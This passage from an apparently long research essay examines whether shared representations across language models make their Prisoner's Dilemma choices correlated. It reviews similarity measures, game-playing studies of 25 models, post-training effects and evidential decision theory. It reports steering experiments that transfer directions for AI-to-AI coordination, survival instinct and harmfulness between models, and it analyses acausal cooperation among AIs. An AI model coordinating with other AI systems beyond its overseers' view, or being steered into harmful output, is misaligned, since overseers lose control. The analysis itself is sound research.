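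Almudévar and Ortega tested whether similar representations lead to similar outputs in 58 image models by *stitching* parts of two networks together with a small trained map, much as Li, Ma and colleagues built their hybrid planners. They divided the accuracy of each hybrid by that of the original network. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1, but many pairs with low similarity also had high ratios. The models did not include transformers, the design behind current language models. A hybrid can also be as accurate as the original while making different mistakes.

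Stitching can also overstate similarity. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether the method rates a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. With connecting maps trained for accuracy on the task, it did so only 64% of the time in one type of image network and 24% in another. They traced the problem to maps that led to the right label by producing activations unlike those the receiving layers normally get. With maps trained only to reproduce the receiving network's usual activations, stitching passed the test every time.

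*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA can be interpreted as the average agreement between the outputs of two networks' linear readouts when both are fitted to the same random targets. Each set of targets assigns a random number to every input, and the fit penalizes large weights. The agreement is averaged over many sets of targets and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

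This explains the scores in the offers example. With a penalty on large weights, a new readout would rely mostly on $s$ in network D and mostly on $o$ in network E, so the two readouts would rarely agree. Unlike the existing readouts on D and F, new ones would have the same targets, so they would agree perfectly. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that nobody intended such measures to show that two networks work by the same mechanism.

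A qualified version of the second step holds. Networks with similar representations should give similar outputs if their readouts were also trained on similar targets. Language models nearly meet this condition in the first stage of training, when they all learn to predict the next token of broadly similar text. Whether the condition still holds when finished models answer questions needs to be tested empirically.

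### Early and late layers in language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that language models converge in how they take in a problem but not in how they reason about it. They studied 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The models answered 800 problems, 200 each from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. For each problem, Usama and Chang recorded every layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer. Most of their scores are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

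They divided each network into two stages using a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict from a layer's activations whether the model will answer correctly. The "decision" stage begins at the first layer where the probe does better than chance. The main comparisons were these:

| Comparison | CKA in the first case | CKA in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before the decision stage / after it | 0.875 | 0.274 |
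| Problems solved by 0–4 of 14 models / by 10–14 | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| The same comparison, mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Problems where the pair's answers differ / match | 0.951 | 0.906 |
| Untrained networks / trained networks | 0.864 | 0.612 |

The fall between early and late layers exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They also found higher similarity on hard problems when they used mutual nearest neighbours, when they included two models with at least 70 billion parameters, and when they tested four models without instruction training. They suggest that attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens, is more diffuse when the model fails to solve a problem, and that this makes different models' representations more alike. Mathematics may be an exception because few calculation methods give the right answer, so models that succeed have to work similarly.

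Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another would answer correctly. They then ablated, or removed, the directions in each model's activations that its probe relied on, and counted how many answers changed. Only 1.5% of answers changed on the problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set. They conclude that the models share the information but that it has little influence on their answers.

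The ablation result is the weakest of these. The probe was only about three percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, which would have been right 62.9% of the time. The 1.5% figure is based on only five problems, although the 5.5% figure has a much better basis. More importantly, the probe predicts whether a model will be right, which it could do by recognising hard problems. Removing a signal of difficulty probably would not change which answer a model picks, so the low rate does not show that models ignore the representations they share.

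The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 may reflect differences in how the models word their replies as much as differences in what they choose. At the last token of the prompt, the final layers are preparing the first token of the reply. Suppose one model always begins "The answer is" and another begins with the letter of its chosen option. The second model's late activations must vary with its choice, but the first model's need not vary much, so their late layers could look very different even if the models always chose the same option. The gap did shrink from 0.60 to 0.52 when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and Usama and Chang attribute this to more structured replies. Elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", but they don't explain how it fits with 0.274.

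Other work finds no such collapse in late layers, at least on ordinary text. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, measuring mutual nearest neighbours on 2,048 web texts. Late layers in different models were about as similar as early and middle ones when compared at the same relative depth.

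Their results also suggest how both findings could be right. When Wolfram and Schein compared one model before and after instruction training, the late layers remained similar on web text but differed on prompts that gave instructions. Usama and Chang's 16 main models had all undergone instruction training, each by its developer's own method, and the prompts in their study asked for answers. The late layers may therefore differ mostly on the kind of input for which developers have trained models differently, which includes strategic dilemmas posed in prompts.

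For each pair of models, Usama and Chang split the problems by whether the two answers matched, then computed CKA on each set. The result does not show that more similar models disagree more, because it compares sets of problems within each pair. The correlated-decisions argument concerns whether pairs of models with higher similarity agree more often than pairs with lower similarity. Which problems end up in each set could also affect the scores. Two models that both get a sum wrong will often give different numbers, so the set with differing answers may contain many mathematics problems. If a set mixes mathematics with other subjects, CKA can be high simply because both models separate the subjects, much as the jellyfish raised the score in the earlier toy example. Usama and Chang also did not calibrate the scores for the number of problems in each set.

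Despite these doubts, two models can clearly have very similar middle layers on problems where they give different answers. The untrained networks show this even more clearly, because there is no reason to expect their outputs to match, yet they had a higher CKA (0.864) than the trained networks and more overlap between nearest neighbours. Some of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design and from features of the prompts that remain after any processing.

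*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) examined which features of a sentence lead different models to represent it similarly. It compared 16 models of up to about 7 billion parameters using representational similarity analysis, which correlates the rank order of all pairwise distances in one network with that in another. The average score at the second-to-last layer was about 0.5 on web text, but it fell to about 0.1 among the closest neighbours. The score for lists of invented words was still 0.31.

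In their main test, Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions. If an alteration barely lowers the similarity score, the feature it changes contributes little to the measured similarity. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed the score, but altering negation reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18.

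Descriptions of a Prisoner's Dilemma depend on distinctions like the first one. "You cooperate and the other player defects" and "The other player cooperates and you defect" use nearly the same words for the worst and best outcomes. Models may well represent the difference, and their choices may depend on it, but Wu and Khosla's result suggests the difference makes up a small part of the overall geometry. It is like the second neuron in network D, which contributes little to the distances but produces half of the output. Two models could treat it differently and still get a high similarity score.

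*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures outputs rather than representations, by comparing the sentences that models and human readers pick out from the same documents. When each picks 14 sentences out of 70, two readers share 4.1, two models share 8.7, and random picks would share 2.8. Agreement between models, corrected for sentence position and length, rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but levelled off at about the agreement between two readers.

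Unlike the river metaphors, this comparison has a human baseline, so the text alone cannot explain why newer models agree so much. About half of the gap between models and readers disappears when both follow the same selection procedure. The rest could come from more similar representations or from more similar later training, and no measurement of the models' hidden layers is available to separate the two.

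### Moving a concept from one model to another

Similarity scores are correlational. To find out whether later layers use the shared structure, one can change a representation and see what happens to the output. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, did this with three chat models: Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They worked in four steps:

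1. Give a source model pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as happiness. The typical difference between the two sets of activations is the concept's direction.
2. Give the same texts to the source model and a target model, and find the linear map $T$ that best predicts the target's activations from the source's.
3. Apply $T$ to the concept's direction.
4. Add the result to the target's activations while it answers new questions.

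The 11 concepts tested included corrigibility, survival instinct and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Each coordination question had two options, and the score is the probability that the model gave to the coordinating option. The harmfulness score is the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful. The last two columns give the results from the two source models.

| Concept | Target model | No change | Target's own direction | Transferred direction | Transferred, with $T$ fitted on a different concept |
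|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Llama 2 | 30% | 75% | 73%, 75% | 79%, 80% |
| Coordination | Qwen2 | 9% | 11% | 11%, 11% | 12%, 13% |
| Coordination | Llama 3.1 | 20% | 32% | 33%, 31% | 29%, 34% |
| Harmfulness | Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 96%, 96% | 94%, 36% |
| Harmfulness | Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 90%, 88% | 42%, 32% |
| Harmfulness | Llama 3.1 | 4% | 100% | 96%, 98% | 38%, 64% |

Directions transferred from another model usually worked about as well as the target model's own. Huang and colleagues count only 4 failures in 216 cases, but their published scores show that 10 of 108 transfers moved the target model slightly the wrong way. A direction from a model with half a billion parameters also made Qwen2 7B behave harmfully more often than it made the smaller model do so.

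This may not answer the worry about readouts, even though the target's own later layers respond to a direction from another model, because the close match with the target's own direction may be almost automatic. Each of the source layers has roughly 3,600 or 4,100 neurons. If there are fewer texts than neurons, a linear map such as $T$ can usually reproduce the target's activations for those texts exactly. For a concept whose direction is an average difference between activations, $T$ then turns the source's average difference into the target's. The procedure would recover the target's own direction even if the two models organised concepts in unrelated ways.

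The last column is a better test, because a map that had only memorised texts about one concept should not work for another. Performance often fell. With one source, for example, harmful responses from Llama 2 dropped from 96% to 36%. But the transferred directions still had large effects, and Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases. Random maps did much worse. On questions with two options, they pushed the probabilities towards 50%, as expected of a vector that only disrupts the model. Such disruption could raise Llama 2's coordination score from 30% to about 50%, but not to 80%. The results are therefore good evidence that these models share some structure across concepts and that their later layers use it.

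Two models can share a direction and still choose differently. Before any intervention, Llama 2 gave the coordinating option a probability of 30% and Qwen2 gave it 9%. The transferred directions raised Llama 2's probability by more than 40 percentage points and Qwen2's by about two. Both models appear to represent coordination with other AIs in related ways, but they differ greatly in how inclined they are to choose it.

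## Whether a shared world model is enough when goals and post-training differ

The gap between Llama 2 and Qwen2 in readiness to coordinate could come from the models' goals or from their decision procedures. Two agents with different goals can still make closely correlated choices, but a difference in procedure can remove the correlation even between agents with the same beliefs and goals.

### One dilemma and three pairs of agents

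Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 always have the same accurate world model. They know the payoffs and each other's goals and decision procedures.

In the simplest pair, both players follow EDT and each wants money for itself. The dependence is 1, as with the two copies earlier, so both cooperate and receive 2.

Two agents can follow the same decision procedure but have different goals. For example, one might want as many otters in the world as possible and the other as many orchids. Each controls a plot of land. The otter agent's plot can support one unit of otters or two of orchids, and the orchid agent's plot can support one unit of orchids or two of otters. Cooperating means using one's plot for the other agent's species. If both cooperate, there are two units of each species, and if neither does, there is one of each. If only the otter agent cooperates,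 there are three units of orchids and no otters.

These are the payoffs of the original dilemma. Each agent chooses between keeping one unit for its own aim and giving two to the other's. If their common procedure works on that description, the labels "otters" and "orchids" don't affect the result, and the two agents must reach the same answer. The dependence is again 1 and both cooperate, although one does so by planting a meadow and the other by digging a pond.

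*One David Lewis defects on another* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a more hostile version, in which two robots are loyal to opposing gangs. They reason identically about prisoner's dilemmas, though not necessarily about anything else. Each would serve an extra month in prison to have the other imprisoned for a year. The writer thinks they should still cooperate.

In the last pair, both players again want money for their own accounts, but one follows CDT and the other EDT. The CDT player defects whatever it expects the other to do. The EDT player knows this, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it defects too. Their choices match, but the dependence is zero because the CDT player would have defected even if the EDT player had cooperated. If the EDT player had mistaken its opponent for a copy of itself, it would have cooperated and received nothing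 while the CDT player received 3.

| Goals | Procedures | Dependence | Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wants its own money | EDT and EDT | 1 | both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Otters; orchids | EDT and EDT | 1 | both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Each wants its own money | CDT and EDT | 0 | both defect | 1, 1 |

The players have the "same goals" only in the sense that each wants money for itself. If both landowners wanted otters and didn't care where the otters lived, they would have no dilemma. They would use both plots for otters and get three units.

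### How goals change the dependence an agent needs

Different goals don't always leave the choice as symmetrical as it is for the otter and orchid agents. Suppose an agent values its own payoff plus $c$ times the other player's. A positive $c$ means that it cares about the other player, and a negative $c$ means that it wants the other to do badly. Repeating the earlier derivation with these values, an evidential reasoner should cooperate when

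$$q_C-q_D>\frac{1-2c}{2-c}$$

| Weight on the other's payoff, $c$ | Dependence must exceed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 |
| −1/12 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.29 |
| 1/2 | 0 |

The gang robots' weight is −1/12, because they would accept one more month of their own time to add twelve to their enemy's. With these payoffs, their hostility raises the dependence threshold for cooperation only from 0.50 to 0.56, so two identical robots still have reason to cooperate. At a weight of −1, the players' interests are completely opposed, and no level of dependence gives them reason to cooperate.

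Two agents with the same decision procedure can choose differently because their goals differ. If both estimate the dependence between their choices at 0.4, an agent that gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/4 cooperates, and one that gives it no weight defects. An agent with a weight above 1/2 cooperates even if the dependence is zero. A self-interested EDT agent that meets such a partner should defect, because its own cooperation is no longer evidence that the partner will cooperate, and it expects 3 from defecting and 2 from cooperating.

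### Correlation with agents that share one's values

The otter and orchid agents share a procedure only by assumption. How often real agents share one matters a great deal for evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which distant agents benefit one another's values. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that such cooperation should guide action, at least for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly "much more correlated with those who share their values than those who don't".

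One reason to expect this pattern is that values and procedures often have the same source. Two agents that reason through an unfamiliar dilemma in similar ways probably had a similar upbringing or similar training, which would tend to give them similar values too. Values may also affect reasoning, since what an agent wants influences which considerations it examines.

A larger version of the land example shows why "much more" matters. Suppose the otter agent knows of 100 other otter agents and 100 orchid agents, each with a plot like those above. Let $d_s$ be the dependence between its choice and that of each agent with the same values, and $d_o$ the dependence for each agent with different values. If it cooperates, it loses one unit of otters on its own plot. It should also expect to lose $100d_s$ units on the other otter agents' plots and gain $200d_o$ on the orchid agents' plots. It should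 therefore cooperate only if

$$200d_o>1+100d_s$$

If both dependences are 0.9, it expects to gain 180 units and lose 91 by cooperating, so it cooperates. If $d_o$ is only 0.3 and $d_s$ is still 0.9, it expects to gain 60 and lose 91, so it uses its plot for otters. Without the other otter agents, a $d_o$ of 0.3 would have been more than enough, because it would have lost only one unit by cooperating. With many agents of both kinds, the absolute level of dependence hardly matters, and cooperation is worthwhile only if $d_o$ is more than about half of $d_s$. If each gift were worth ten units, $d_o$ would need to be more than about a tenth of $d_s$.

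Supporters of cooperation across values can reply that agents with different aims may still face the same abstract choice. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and answers written by supporters, suggests that this choice is whether to commit to helping the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. If agents can make such a commitment, many would naturally think of it, and it is presented to all of them in roughly the same way, then large differences in their values and available actions don't matter. This would bring $d_o$ close to $d_s$, as with the original pair of landowners.

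A commenter on the same post questions whether an agent can make the commitment in the required sense. Suppose an agent resolves today to help others' values, and next year has the chance to do something much better for those values than for its own. It has to decide again. By then its choice may be connected only to the choices of agents in the same situation, who may be few and much like it. The commenter also considers cruder ways of binding oneself, such as joining a community with different values. But the more precisely an agent specifies such a step, the fewer agents elsewhere face the same decision.

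The commenter's objection seems strong for humans, who can't easily bind their future selves. It would be weaker for an agent that could rewrite its own goals or procedure. The supporters allow that agents may fall into several clusters and have acausal influence only within their own. DiGiovanni's claim would then be that agents cluster largely by their values.

Language models from different companies may be an unusual case, because they learn to predict much of the same text in pretraining but then go through different post-training. If post-training changed their goals but not their decision procedure, they could be like the otter and orchid agents. If it also changed the procedure, they could be like the CDT and EDT players.

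### Cooperation among 25 language models

Models from different companies behave differently in games, most of all in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with a reported 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Prompts described the payoffs in words and labelled the options with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, so that a model could not react to the word "cooperate". Most games lasted ten rounds. The models knew the number of rounds in advance and could see all of both players' earlier moves.

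Affonso compares the spread of scores using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination (games where players mostly gain by matching each other) and 0.11 for strategic depth (games that reward thinking several steps ahead). Cooperation rates, by contrast, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The contrast remains but is less stark when all three are on the same scale, with coordination scores spanning 23 percentage points, strategic depth 36 and cooperation 70.

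The company that developed a model was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Anthropic's four largest models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Other companies' models were much less consistent. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. The newest models tested have since been superseded, and given shifts this large, their successors may cooperate at different rates.

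The overall rates are also not strictly comparable, because the models did not all face the same opponents. Nine frontier models, including those four from Anthropic, played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The other 16 also played one another. A model that cooperates with cooperators will have a lower rate if it meets many defectors, which could explain part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's large models and its smaller Haiku models. The frontier models played only one trial per combination of game and opponent. Affonso's counts for the two groups add up to almost 58,000 trials, which does not match the reported total.

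Responses to an opponent's previous move give a fairer comparison:

| Model | Cooperated overall | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | In round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano defected even against cooperators, so its opponents' behavior can't explain its low cooperation rate. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

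It is hard to tell whether these differences come from goals or from procedures. Affonso interprets Claude's cooperation in the last round as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake, and Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection as the end of a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But a player that valued both payoffs equally would cooperate in the last round even against a defector, and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperates with an opponent that has just defected. Claude may care about fairness instead, or it may not reason backwards from the last round, which Affonso accepts is possible. Each explanation fits the observed rates, but they have different consequences for dependence.

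Affonso analysed word frequencies in the models' written reasoning and found, for example, that Anthropic's models mention "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as others. He did not measure internal representations, so his results cannot establish whether GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 represent the game differently or have similar representations but use them differently. Affonso attributes the shared competence to pretraining and the differences in cooperation to post-training. This is plausible, but companies also choose different pretraining data and model sizes, and he tested no models without post-training.

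The games are also a poor guide to the one-shot dilemma because most are repeated. In a ten-round game, even a CDT player can have reason to cooperate if it thinks its opponent will reciprocate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, almost all the models defected in the standard one-shot game. So models that respond very differently to an opponent's past moves may still make the same choice in a one-shot game.

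### What post-training changes inside a model

Comparisons of the same model at different stages suggest that much of the structure of its representations survives post-training, so it may still matter that two models learned from similar text beforehand. *PRISM* (2026) compared three models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training reinforces the responses that score well. CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.998 at every layer on Wikipedia passages, web text and mathematics problems. Nearly all the measurable change from the original model had come from an earlier stage of training on selected data.

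Those scores use activations averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, so they could easily miss a change at the last token, where the model is about to begin its answer. None of the inputs posed a strategic choice either, so a model could have learned to treat such choices differently without much effect on the scores.

Other comparisons show larger changes near the output. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), training on tasks such as translation and question answering changed the later layers most in all four models. A case study in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the greatest change at the third-to-last layer, and the pattern was almost the same across three training runs. Both results fit Wolfram and Schein's finding that instruction training mainly affected late layers,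 and only on prompts that gave instructions.

How similarly two models represent a text can also depend on whether one of them wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained to follow instructions represented eight features, such as how uncertain the model had been about the latest token. On text that the instruction-trained model had not written, the two models represented seven of the eight features along similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. On text that it had written, the similarities were all negative, between −0.06 and −0.38. Yet CKA, which ignores such changes of direction, remained at least 0.79 for six of the features.

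This result is a problem for predicting choices from similarity scores, because language models make their choices while generating their own text, but researchers usually calculate the scores on text that someone else wrote. The change in direction might not matter if later layers changed to match it, as the readouts in the linear networks could.

*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) further trained copies of Llama-3-8B on differently modified texts and measured how far each copy's final-layer representations moved from the original's. Copies that moved further fitted their new training text better and predicted other text worse, but the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.35 in magnitude. This distance was therefore a weak guide to how well a copy predicted text, let alone to what it would choose.

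*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found a stronger relationship, though without any additional training. It tested 17 models with 20 system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a conversation. Models whose representations changed across more layers also tended to vary more in their outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.761. The study measured output variation by word overlap, so two different explanations for the same choice would count as a change in behaviour. The correlation also concerns how much each model responds to instructions, and does not show that two models with similar representations respond in the same way.

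Even small overall changes to a model can affect more than the behaviour a developer wanted to change. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* reports a test on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, in which ordinary training on one task altered components the model also used for another. Freezing those components during training improved its later performance on the other task by 4% to 46%, depending on the pair of tasks. Training on customer service or programming could likewise affect how a model handles a dilemma, even if the training included no dilemmas.

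### How far trained behaviour spreads

A one-shot dilemma against a near-copy is presumably rare in training, so the effect of post-training on a model's decision there depends on how well it generalizes to unfamiliar situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model facing an unusual dilemma may therefore fall back on habits from pretraining. Models from different companies are more alike in those habits than in their post-training, so their decisions could be more correlated in unusual situations than in ordinary ones.

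Some post-training affects behaviour well beyond the situations it covers. Anthropic found in May 2026 that training Claude on documents about its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves, and teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked better. That kind of training seems more likely than demonstrations to change how a model reasons about an unfamiliar dilemma.

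The effect of post-training also depends on the training that came before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then gave them conventional alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications. Conversely, models with different post-training may still make the same choices.

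If Affonso is right about the role of post-training, his results suggest that its effects can be broad. Cooperation varied enormously in his abstract games with lettered options, which look little like the conversations that companies usually train on. This is compatible with Lindsey's report, because training that fails to spread the character a developer wants can still spread something else. Affonso cites work by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave in unrelated areas.

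Testing models before and after post-training would separate these explanations better than comparing only finished models. Affonso cites one such comparison, by Cheung and colleagues, in which post-training amplified models' bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas. A similar test could give each company's base and finished models the same one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma prompts. If the base models chose alike and the finished models did not, post-training would be the likely cause. If the finished models still chose alike, researchers would need to vary what each model knew about its opponent, because agreement alone would not reveal any dependence.

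## What deliberation and self-knowledge do to the correlation

The dependence between two agents' choices is relative to what the choosing agent knows, including what it knows about itself. An agent that examines its own inclinations before acting can therefore weaken or even remove the dependence without changing its partner.

### How self-knowledge removes a correlation

Take the earlier example of a shared tendency and apply it to 200 pairs of agents. In 100 pairs both agents cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other 100 both cooperate 10% of the time. Within each pair the agents choose independently. The expected counts are these:

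| Pairs considered | First agent's choice | Number of pairs | Second agent cooperates in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 200 | cooperate | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| all 200 | defect | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| the 90% type | cooperate | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| the 90% type | defect | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| the 10% type | cooperate | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| the 10% type | defect | 90 | 9 | 10% |

An agent that doesn't know its type should use the first two rows. They give the dependence of 0.64 found earlier, which is enough for an evidential reasoner to cooperate. An agent that knows its type should use the rows for that type, where the partner cooperates at the same rate whatever the agent does. Philosophers say that the type *screens off* one choice from the other. The dependence is then zero, so the evidential reasoner defects.

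The agent doesn't have to be certain of its type for this to matter. If it gives probability $r$ to being the 90% type, the dependence is

$$\frac{0.64\,r(1-r)}{0.09+0.64\,r(1-r)}$$

The dependence exceeds one half only while $r$ is between about 0.17 and 0.83. If the agent notices a slight pull towards cooperating, and such a pull is a 90% reliable sign of the cooperative type, the dependence falls to 0.39 and the agent should defect.

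That pull is the "tickle" in the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells and others used to protect EDT from cases where its advice looks wrong. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. EDT seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The defence is that the lesion leads to smoking through the desire, so someone who has already noticed the desire learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. EDT then permits smoking, as CDT does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the same argument removes the evidential reason to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", but cooperating isn't good news to an agent that already knows its type.

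Philosophers disagree about when the defence works. Critics have used step-by-step models of deliberation to argue that introspection doesn't reliably break such correlations. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that a better account of rational deliberation yields processes in which it does, though he calls his proposal modest. Eells originally assumed that a common cause and its effects form a *conjunctive fork*, meaning that the effects are independent of each other once the cause is held fixed. The lower rows of the table have this property. Eells and Sober defend evidential decision theory without this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*. The assumption is strong for similar agents, because two agents of the same type may also share whatever makes them depart from their usual behaviour.

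### Convergence as a known common cause

Screening off creates a problem for the argument from convergence to correlated choices. Suppose shared training leads all large models to represent the dilemma alike, and each therefore defects 97% of the time. Any two of them will make the same choice in at least 94% of cases. But a model that knows the 97% figure, and thinks the remaining 3% is independent noise, learns nothing about its partner from its own choice. The better the evidence for convergence, the more precisely a model could know how systems like it behave, and the less it would learn from its own decision. The argument would therefore work best for an agent unaware of it, but language models could well learn of it, since researchers publish tests of how they play such games and developers train later models on text from the internet.

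An evidentialist can reply that knowing how often two agents cooperate doesn't settle the dependence between their choices, which is also affected by what causes the exceptions. Suppose each agent cooperates in 90% of dilemmas and knows it. If each agent's exceptions come from its own random draw, the dependence is zero. If they come from details of the particular dilemma, which both agents see and process in the same way, the agents always match and the dependence is 1. Neither agent knows whether this dilemma is an exception until it has worked through those details. An agent that is still deciding doesn't yet know the result of its reasoning, so on this view introspection removes correlations that come from inclinations but leaves those that come from unfinished reasoning.

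Language models have both kinds of variation, and the two are hard to separate. A model usually picks each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, and each copy draws separately. This randomness also affects the model's reasoning, so two copies given the same prompt can reach opposite conclusions. In one experiment, described at the end of this section, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten runs on an identical prompt. Two copies that each cooperate independently 70% of the time would match in 58% of cases, and someone who knew the 70% figure would learn nothing about one copy's choice from the other's. But if a model did not know whether its weights gave a 70% or 10% chance of cooperating on that prompt, its own choice would still be evidence about which it was, and so about what the other copy would do.

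### When both agents reason about the tie

An agent that defects because it has learned its type has reached a new decision by new reasoning, and its partner may have reasoned the same way. If both members of a 90% pair do this, both defect, and the 90% rate no longer describes them. The argument from screening off now links their decisions. An evidential reasoner can then ask what accepting that argument would reveal about its partner. If the partner would accept it in exactly the same circumstances, accepting it leads to a payoff of 1 and rejecting it leads to 2, so the agent has a reason to reject it. The agent can then ask the same question about that reason, so a correlation supports cooperation only if it still holds after both agents have thought about it.

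Exact copies with the same inputs and no randomness stay correlated however long they think. Near-copies might diverge at any step. Suppose each round of reflection has a 10% chance of permanently separating their reasoning, after which their choices are independent. The dependence between their choices is then 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven, so an evidential reasoner that expected to think for seven rounds should defect. Reflection could also strengthen the correlation. If the dilemma has one correct answer, as Hofstadter believed, careful thought should lead agents to the same choice even if they initially favored different ones.

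More thinking can also remove the dependence between the agents' choices. An agent that reasons much better than its partner may work out what the partner will do. Its own choice then gives it no new evidence about the partner's, and if it predicts cooperation, it gets 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating. Two equally capable agents can't both do this, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and the simulation would never finish. Evidential cooperation therefore requires an agent to understand its partner well enough to see the resemblance between them, but not well enough to predict the partner's choice.

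Agents might escape the regress if they began with a shared belief about how their choices relate. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, calls such a belief a *self-confirming linking* if it is true whenever the agents believe it. Only some beliefs qualify in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the table, both players hold the same belief and choose the action with the highest value given that belief.

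| What both players believe about the other | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | What both do | Does the belief fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will do what I do | 2 | 1 | cooperate | yes |
| It will do the opposite | 0 | 3 | defect | no |
| It will defect whatever I do | 0 | 1 | defect | yes |

The first and third beliefs are both consistent with the behaviour they produce, so two equally intelligent pairs could settle into different outcomes. The first belief produces cooperation without any measurement of similarity, but a player that holds it alone gets nothing. Armstrong therefore builds his theory on agents openly promising to link their decisions in this way, and he presents it as a practical proposal rather than an account of ideal rationality. The promises are meant to extend to agents that aren't identical. He points out that even identical agents may want different outcomes,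 like two nationalists in different countries who both say "my country right or wrong".

As in an embedded equilibrium, players that always cooperate never test their belief about what would happen if one of them defected. A promise to match the other player, whether that player cooperates or defects, would make up for the lack of a test, provided the promise governed what each player did.

### An estimate that experience tests only in part

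Some writers on acausal cooperation argue that beliefs about dependence are partly subjective. An evidential reasoner has to estimate the chance that its partner cooperates if the reasoner itself cooperates ($q_C$) and if it defects ($q_D$). It takes only one of these actions, so it can test only one of the estimates.

Suppose an agent has defected in a thousand one-shot dilemmas against agents like itself, and 2% of its partners cooperated. This record supports a $q_D$ of 0.02 but contains no direct evidence about $q_C$. If the agent guesses that $q_C$ is 0.3, it expects 0.6 from cooperating and 1.04 from defecting, so it keeps defecting and never finds out whether the guess was too low. If it guesses 0.9, it expects 1.8 from cooperating, so it cooperates and soon learns whether the guess was right.

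Two agents could therefore agree about every fact that either has observed and still disagree about whether to cooperate. This matters for the argument from convergence because the pressures Huh and colleagues describe act through training tasks, where a model that represents the data less accurately performs worse. A model's guess about $q_C$ could be badly off without hurting its performance on such tasks. World models might then converge on almost everything except the quantity that an evidential reasoner needs for this decision.

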